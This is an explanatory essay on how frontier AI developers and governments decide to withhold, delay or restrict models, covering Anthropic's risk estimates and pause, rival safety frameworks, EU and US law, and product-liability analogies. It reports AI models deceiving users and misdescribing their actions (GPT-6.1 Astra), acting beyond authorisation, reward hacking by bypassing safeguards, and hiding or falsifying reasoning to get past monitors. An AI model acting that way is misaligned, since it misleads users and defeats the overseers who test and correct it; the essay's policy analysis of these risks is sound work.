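This equation is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, but nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it. Anthropic instead argued step by step that the result was small. For example, it claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities because they did badly in tests that required reasoning without writing it down. These steps led to a rating of "very low", the same as in February, but the company raised it to "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) connects the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

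Raising the rating was sensible, since several other steps fail if the models are better at hiding things than they seem. A training error also damaged some of the evidence about how well they hide things. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to the process that calculated rewards, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The error affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5.

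Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given group with the necessary resources would try to make a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these figures gives a risk per group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which would fit about ten such groups. He thinks even the top of that range is too low, partly because he considers an accidental release much more likely than Anthropic does.

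A one-in-50 chance per decade is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic calculated that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. It also thought a new weapon might do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, so a 0.2% yearly chance of that would double the expected damage. Much of this danger would exist without Anthropic's models, and only the part they add should count against them. If they added a tenth of it, the expected damage could still be tens of billions of dollars a year. A risk that the company rated "low" could therefore require very large benefits to justify it.

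The estimate also depends on safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months before anyone noticed. About 50,000 people were involved. The contractors were giving feedback on models, so most presumably had no interest in weapons.

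Anthropic's account of the benefits was mainly about the company. Anthropic cited its cautious handling of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for laws such as California's SB 53, its alignment research, and its openness about risk. It concluded that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test.

These may be good reasons to want Anthropic at the frontier instead of a less careful company. But most of them, unlike a drug's benefits, aren't benefits that a particular model gives its users. They would support releasing almost any model that kept Anthropic among the leaders, so they do little to show whether a given model is worth its risk. Mowshowitz sees some merit in them, but notes that Anthropic can't be objective about its own value.

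Outside reviewers have had a limited role. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development. Its original review found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. A METR review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

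The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, but didn't ask for one for the August report.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by arguing that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, Anthropic said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

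The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model fell just short of a higher threshold, because declaring that the model had reached it would have required the company to add expensive safeguards or stop. A policy that lets the company report a high risk and continue reduces that incentive, though a high rating could still bring bad publicity and new regulation.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused. If it had kept the promise and relied on the exception for rivals, they expected it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do. But they also recognised that the change gave up a warning that might persuade governments to act. A pause would be believable because Anthropic would have to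 sacrifice a great deal, and a report that describes the risk as unacceptable while defending a release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

They also thought that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation, which could bind everyone. Anthropic has since done more of this. In June 2026, it proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents (Anthropic, 2026).

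Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that some of its employees had presented the old policy as binding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Sam Bowman, another employee, defended the new policy but conceded that the company had misjudged how much progress there would be on policy and coordination. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise.

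Mowshowitz also points out that the old exception applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to pass one first. This is a serious weakness in the collective-action argument. A company that has fallen behind can reasonably claim that stopping would change little, but a company in front helps set the pace that it says it can't leave to others. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead partly answers this, but the promise covers only highly capable models and requires clear evidence about competitors.

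### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower in every category. Under the April 2025 version, before OpenAI releases a model with "high" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.

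A group of OpenAI staff assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. The rule still sets a threshold, because the developer can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the model's benefits. But "sufficiently" is vague enough that two honest reviewers could accept very different amounts of risk.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a model that has high or critical capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's because an expected release of a dangerous model isn't enough. OpenAI started rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after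 the Hugging Face breach.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, staff must prepare a safety case when a model reaches one of these levels, and a company governance body must find the case adequate before external release. For some levels, this also applies to large-scale internal use. The company warned in the February 2025 version that its adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

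Meta's framework of February 2025 had two main thresholds. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would make such a catastrophe significantly easier without fully enabling it, Meta would not release the model until safeguards had brought the risk down to a moderate level. The word "uniquely" makes the higher threshold depend on what other tools can do, so Meta might not have to stop work on a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available.

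### Commitments in Seoul and powers in Brussels

Governments have also tried to write rules about withholding models, with very different answers to the question of who decides.

| Rule | Who decides | Test for release | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The developer | Safeguards keep severe risks below the developer's own thresholds | The developer has to satisfy only itself |
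| EU Code of Practice (2025) | The developer, reporting to the EU's AI Office | Risks are acceptable under the developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| EU AI Act's power of withdrawal | The European Commission | Withdrawal is not "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission must justify intervening |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer, then a court | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The state's attorney general must prove a violation |
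| New York's RAISE Act (as passed in 2025) | The developer, then a court | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The state's attorney general must prove a violation |

Sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024. Each agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is the clearest threshold rule the industry has accepted. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, so it can comply by raising them. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the commitments, because it now lets the company go ahead with a model whose risks it considers high if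 it believes the benefits are greater.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents or help with weapons. They can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to define tiers of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and leave a margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take suitable measures, which may include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it, and then assess the risks again. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused.

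The safety margin is the Code's most useful addition, because it makes poor evidence count against release. But each developer writes its own criteria, so two developers could still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

However, the Commission can overrule a developer's decision. Since August 2026 it has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also demand safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act doesn't repeat that condition for a withdrawal, but a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the more drastic measure. The Commission can talk to the developer first and accept binding promises instead of ordering these measures. If a developer disobeys an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is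 higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale while officials gather evidence.

### American bans on unreasonable risk

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

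Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by their use in high-risk settings. SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, contains no such ban.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar prohibition. Its definition of critical harm required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the ban with disclosure requirements much like California's.

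Neither bill defined an unreasonable risk. Courts would probably have borrowed from negligence law, which considers how likely and serious the harm is, how burdensome precautions would be, and often how useful the activity is. The bans would then have worked as balancing tests, but a judge could have enforced them. The developer would have decided first whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general would have had to prove in court that the decision was wrong. If nobody could establish how dangerous a model was, the developer would probably have won.

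Three proposals before the US Congress would give that decision to a federal regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

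If a regulator can only block a model, the model goes on sale unless the regulator acts before release. If the developer needs approval, the model stays off the market while the regulator decides, as thalidomide stayed off the US market while Frances Kelsey reviewed it for the FDA.

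## Models that were withheld, delayed or restricted

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so they have mostly decided for themselves when to hold one back. OpenAI held back GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Its evidence was mainly the quality of the model's writing, since nobody had yet misused it. OpenAI published a small version and shared the full one only with a few research partners. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates had published their own replica.

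OpenAI ended the restriction after nine months without having fixed anything. It did so because the danger looked smaller than it had feared, and because withholding the original achieved very little once a replica was public.

### Models that are good at hacking

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could also use it to find flaws to exploit, so Anthropic gave access only to about 50 companies and other organisations that build or maintain important software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the company thought the model too dangerous to release, partly because it was so good at bypassing cybersecurity defences.

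This delay could reduce the danger even if Anthropic made no progress on safeguards, because later users of the model could not exploit the flaws that the selected organisations had already repaired.

The public got access to this class of model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Next Web describes it as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic still considered Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Fable 5 therefore still had the dangerous ability, and Anthropic relied on the safeguards to keep the public from using it. The safeguards also caused problems for honest customers, and within two days Anthropic had to change course after critics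 complained that it was quietly downgrading certain requests.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government's intervention led to its shutdown on 12 June. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models the week before. Under the order's main terms, quoted by the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, federal agencies were to develop a classified benchmark for deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, which makes the intervention over Fable more surprising.

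The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saw a possible justification in Anthropic's own decision about Mythos 5. If users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, they would have something close to the model that Anthropic had refused to sell them. This is a good argument, but it is weaker the more skill and time an attacker would need. Outsiders can't settle the matter with the government's benchmark, because the test is classified and they can't see how dangerous a model must be before officials want to hold it back.

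The intervention did not keep this line of models off the market permanently. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and customers could still use it in early December (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, presumably because of similar worries about hacking. This request was milder, because it would limit who could use the model at first but not stop OpenAI from selling it.

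OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, after rating it Critical for cyber capability. Under the company's 2025 framework, that level was meant for a model that could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI decided that stronger safeguards made the model fit for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether users could jailbreak the model, whether it obeyed restrictions and warnings, and whether it deceived users, for example when its search tool was broken. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested the model's alignment.

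### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, from October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that OpenAI had built the model to handle more demanding tasks with less human help. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

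Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, "such as model laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users about the work it had done. Her statement contains no scores, so outsiders can't tell from it how far the model fell short.

The improvement and the faults may be connected. Training a model not to stop early or leave part of a job undone might also make it less likely to stop and ask for permission. This is only a guess, but if it is right, OpenAI would find it harder to remove that fault without making the product less useful.

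OpenAI released a model with a Critical rating and then withheld one for dishonesty and overstepping. The two decisions are compatible because filters and access controls can help stop the minority of users who make most of the dangerous cyber requests, but they do little about a model that misleads honest customers.

OpenAI was already being more cautious after the Hugging Face breach. Stanciuc writes that it had suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools.

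Withholding the model did customers fairly little harm. They missed an improvement but could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was also a frontier model. The harm to OpenAI is harder to judge. The company had described the withheld model as "state-of-the-art" at computer use, software engineering and science, as Ray reported, and it cancelled the launch shortly before its annual developer conference.

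The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. OpenAI made the decision itself and withheld GPT-6.1 from every customer. It said it would work on making its next models safer, but did not promise to repair GPT-6.1 and release it later. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ended the wait for customers but does not by itself establish that OpenAI had fixed the faults.

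### Anthropic's pause

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes several steps that Anthropic had taken to slow its own work. The steps cover different activities and end under different conditions, though some news reports treated them as one. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

| Step | What Anthropic stopped or limited | Reason | When it ends |
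|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When Anthropic has improved the filters |
| Limit on internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Testing was unfinished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | No date given |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | More time to protect model weights and improve alignment | In January, or later if progress is too slow |
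| Waiting period | Use of each newly trained frontier model in research on making models more capable | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself | 14 days after training |

Only the release pause keeps finished models from the public. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers the company uses to filter misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei added that the pause had delayed some launches.

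Six weeks is the minimum delay to pretraining, from November to January. The release pause has no fixed length, and could end sooner if the filters improve quickly or last much longer if they don't. Johnson also confuses the two, describing the release as delayed by six weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) treats the training delay as a pause in releases.

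Amodei said the release pause was recent but did not say when it began. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either started after that date or did not apply to those models.

His statement lists no exceptions, but it is narrower than some headlines suggested. The pause covers only the "general" release of new frontier models. Anthropic can therefore keep selling the models it has already released, and Rojas found that it had withdrawn none of them. The company also seems free to launch smaller models, and the pause would not necessarily prevent it from giving a new frontier model to selected partners. Anthropic and OpenAI were already releasing some models to partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The training delay is also only partial, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale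 research that Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

The condition for ending the pause is clear in principle but hard for outsiders to check. Amodei did not say what share of attacks the filters must stop, or how many honest requests they may block by mistake. Anthropic itself will judge when the filters are good enough, but it has given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, "employee-like access", so these evaluators may be able to see whether the filters have improved.

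*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to wanting to meet "a higher standard of safety", not to any incident. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from model building to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.

Anthropic took these steps alone, although in February it had dropped its promise to pause. Acting alone is consistent with its collective-action argument if the delay is short enough for the company to stay near the front. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than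 two weeks, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that shareholders will always punish a developer for caution.

### Whether every risk can be fixed

Amodei argued that developers can make the risks of AI very small if they train models carefully, learn to see what is happening inside them, and hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He opposed stopping AI development altogether because he thought AI could be developed safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

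That promise to act if no fix exists concerns AI development as a whole and doesn't specify when Anthropic should give up on a particular model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that good practice can make the risks acceptable without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree mainly about much more capable models, for which a record of safe releases is weak evidence.

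Amodei wants Congress to require companies to hold models back in some cases. He proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A federal centre for AI standards could decide when that was necessary. He preferred this to limiting the computing power available for research, because companies would have a reason to improve their safeguards if that let them resume work.

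He also wanted developers to remain liable for negligence, even if they had obeyed the new legislation.

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are less confident than Amodei that safeguards will catch up. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, wrote on 24 November that many staff no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

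They gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version that gets past the monitor.

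One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. This is a more serious problem than a weak filter, because developers could no longer rely on better test results to show that they had fixed a fault. Tools that examine a model's internal activity might help, and Amodei's optimism depends partly on those tools becoming good enough.

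The report is significant because employees know about models that outsiders can't examine. But its sources are anonymous, "many" could still be a small share of two large workforces, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. The report also describes only what staff believe, and doesn't establish that either company has decided that a particular model can never be released.

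The companies' replies did not settle that question. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which could still give the public some of the benefits. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can use the proof without access to the model. Some insiders want the companies to sell products for business and science while keeping the underlying models to themselves.

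### Waiting for a fix, limiting access, or giving up

Anthropic's release pause is the clearest example of a developer waiting for a fix, because the company has named the safeguard it needs to improve. OpenAI similarly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but put its effort into later models instead of repairing it. OpenAI also withheld GPT-2 for a time, then released it without fixing anything.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and offered a related model to the public once that model had safeguards, combining restricted access with waiting for a fix. The request about GPT-5.6 concerned only who could use the model and when. The government's action against Fable 5 was harsher because it removed users' access to a model already on sale. GPT-6 Astra belongs in none of these groups, because OpenAI thought its safeguards were sufficient and released it.

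No developer in these cases said that it was withholding a model because no fix was possible. Anthropic came closest with Mythos 5, which it considered too dangerous for the public without safeguards, but it had a safer version to sell. Anthropic also had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2, but that does not mean it had concluded that the model could not be made safe.

Such cases might exist without the public knowing. Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to launch it within weeks. If a developer decides much earlier that a model cannot be fixed, it may never give it a public name or release date, and it has little commercial reason to announce the failure.

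## Whether the legal and medical tests carry over to AI models

A developer that had a model nobody could make safe might borrow the tests that courts and drug regulators already use. Judges and legislators devised those tests for pills, swimming pools and handguns, and borrowing them for AI depends on five assumptions:

1. A frontier model is a product.
2. It has a definable use, so that someone can weigh its benefits against its risks.
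3. Its developer can measure those benefits and risks before release.
4. The developer can limit access to people for whom the benefits outweigh the risks.
5. Withholding the model removes the risk.

If all five are true, a regulator could judge a model much as the FDA judges a drug. If one is false, some of the tests may still work. For example, a claim that a company was negligent to sell something doesn't depend on whether the thing is legally a product. A regulator that refuses a product outright also doesn't need a way to limit access to it.

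### Whether a model is a product

American courts apply strict liability for defects to products but not to services, and usually not to the ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether a chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, allegedly after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss her design claim, arguing that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway refused, holding that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

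Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as extending to AI the reasoning courts had used for social media, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the chatbot's status remained open. Both descriptions are defensible, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's facts are true, and the parties settled before anyone tested them. Conway also declined to rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. If the output is speech, developers could claim constitutional protection for it.

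OpenAI is contesting the same point in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. It has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In California, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together a group of suits against the company in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review counts twelve, and reports that the claimants accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without properly testing the effects of its tendency to flatter users. The family in one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

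A more serious difficulty is that chatbots often do harm through the information they give people. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) discusses a case about *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Foragers who relied on the book became severely ill, but a federal appeals court dismissed their product claims because the book's contents were "pure thought and expression". Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, since a pilot uses a chart directly, like an instrument. A developer whose model explained how to make a pathogen would compare the model to the mushroom book. That comparison is much weaker for a model that breaks into a stranger's computer, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading what the model writes.

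Sharkey would define a product by whether a company mass-produces it and exposes the public to widespread harm, rather than by whether it is tangible. ChatGPT would be a product because every customer starts with the same code, but a model adapted to one law firm's work might be a service. Judges haven't agreed on this approach. In suits over social media, a California state court held that product liability assumes "a product is a static thing", while a federal court there considered each feature of the platforms separately.

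Legislators can settle whether an AI model is a product by defining it as one. The EU's new directive counts software as a product. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute drafted for American states, would count frontier models as products even when developers supply them as a service. It would also prevent developers from defending themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a state bill with a similar purpose.

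Whether a model counts as a product may matter less than all this litigation suggests. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. A claimant who shows that a model is a product must still prove a defect, which is difficult when nobody knows of a safer design.

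The Future of Life Institute's bill would make that easier. Courts would consider whether a person had a genuine ability to understand, direct and override the model in time to prevent the harm. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence, so a developer that had applied every known safeguard could still be liable under the bill, whereas comment k might excuse that developer.

### A use to weigh the benefits against

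The FDA approved bedaquiline for tuberculosis patients who had no other effective treatment. Nobody can write a similarly narrow label for a model that people use for homework, contracts and vaccine research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends that AI regulators borrow a good deal from the FDA. But it concedes that the FDA mostly assesses safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts, so the agency's methods may miss a general model's unexpected abilities.

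The institute would have a regulator approve the model itself, while the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine would approve particular uses. Approving particular uses looks manageable, since the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI when *Certified Safe* (2024) appeared. But approving a hospital's use of a model doesn't settle whether the same model should be available to someone who wants to attack the hospital's computers.

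If a model's danger comes from one ability, such as detailed help with redesigning viruses, a regulator doesn't have to add up everything the model is good for. It can compare the model with a version that lacks that ability, much as a jury compares a saw with and without a guard. Both versions serve people who want help with contracts equally well, so the regulator can leave those users out and consider how much biologists need the ability.

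Dishonesty and overstepping affect every use of a model, so for these risks it is better to compare the model with the best one already on sale, as the FDA considers current treatments. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost only its advantages over GPT-6 Astra. Most new models improve on an existing one, so the benefit of a single release is usually much smaller than the benefit of AI in general.

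A model may also change after a regulator has assessed it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that drug regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. But developers and customers retrain AI models, attach them to new tools and build them into other software, and any of these changes can alter the risk. If one modified version causes an accident, it is hard to know what that implies about the others.

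Courts have dealt with products that other people alter. Sharkey describes a US Supreme Court ruling that a company could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos in parts that others had added to its turbines. She suggests that an AI developer might have a similar duty to warn or add safeguards if it learned that people were retraining its image generator to produce child abuse images. Under the model bill, the developer would still count as the manufacturer after routine retraining, and after any change it should have known that releasing the model would make possible. These rules help to decide who pays for harm, but not which changes are large enough to need a new approval from a regulator.

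### Measuring the risk before release

Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know what it looks like, how to test for it and where it can lead. Trials usually include enough patients to detect the more common forms. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything comparable for AI catastrophes is perhaps the greatest obstacle to copying the FDA's approach.

A danger that people can describe but can't assign a probability to is different from one that nobody has imagined, which testers can't look for. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests to see how financial institutions would cope with bad conditions, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

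A test can also mislead the people who run it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that a finished model's behaviour during testing is an unreliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. In one of his examples, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and eliminated the faster ones. The population sped up anyway, because some organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. These organisms were very simple programs, which shows that even a simple system can defeat a test if the process that produced it favours passing.

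Running more tests gives only limited reassurance. By the rule of three, a failure rate of 3 in a million remains plausible even after a million test requests with no serious failure. At a billion public requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 serious failures daily. The true figure might be higher, because the rule assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, and attackers deliberately look for requests that don't.

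Drug regulators refuse a drug when the evidence for it is inadequate. For catastrophic risks, the same policy could keep every sufficiently capable model off the market, since no developer could supply adequate evidence. Some people would welcome that, but the policy would then treat careful and careless developers' models alike. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the most restrictive response just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

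Regulators might instead borrow the idea of a surrogate marker, like the sputum tests in the bedaquiline trials. Developers can measure whether a model helps beginners with some of the steps in making a weapon, or whether it finds exploitable flaws in real software, without waiting for an attack. Doctors can check a surrogate against what eventually happens to patients, but there are no mass deaths from such attacks to show whether a score on a weapons test predicts them.

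Common harms are much easier to measure. A developer could run an ordinary controlled trial, giving half the volunteers the old model and half the new one, then comparing how often each model gives dangerous medical advice, misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. The trial might take only a few weeks. Harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, would take longer to detect, as cancer from DES did.

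### Whether anyone can act as the prescriber

Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation relies heavily on professions and institutions whose counterparts in AI are still at an early stage. A doctor who prescribes thalidomide, for example, examines the patient, knows the alternatives and normally earns nothing from the sale. Pharmacists and insurers provide further checks.

The closest counterpart at present is a developer that vets its own customers, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. But the developer makes money by approving customers. It may also know very little about which employees will use the model, or for what. Registration for fast-acting fentanyl failed for a similar reason. A government could do the vetting instead, as the Trump administration proposed for GPT-5.6, but officials can't approve millions of customers one at a time.

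Liability could give sellers a reason to vet more carefully. Wentworth (2023) argues in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* that some people will always misuse a widely available product, so only its maker can reduce misuse overall. If makers had to pay for the harm, they would include the cost in the price, and products that did more good than harm would stay on sale.

Readers of Wentworth's post objected that malice is different from carelessness. A designer can prevent pilots from confusing two levers by changing one of them, but an attacker adapts to each new safeguard. Wentworth replied that the seller should still pay but be able to recover the money from the culprit. If a culprit could do far more damage than they could pay for, the seller should know its customers and, in effect, insure everyone else against them. The seller would then be a kind of prescriber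 with its own money at stake, which is a good incentive until the damage exceeds what the seller can pay too. One reader asked whether this policy meant the 11 September attacks should have bankrupted Boeing. A reply put the bill at about $500 million, which Boeing could probably have paid, but that figure was based on only about $150,000 per death.

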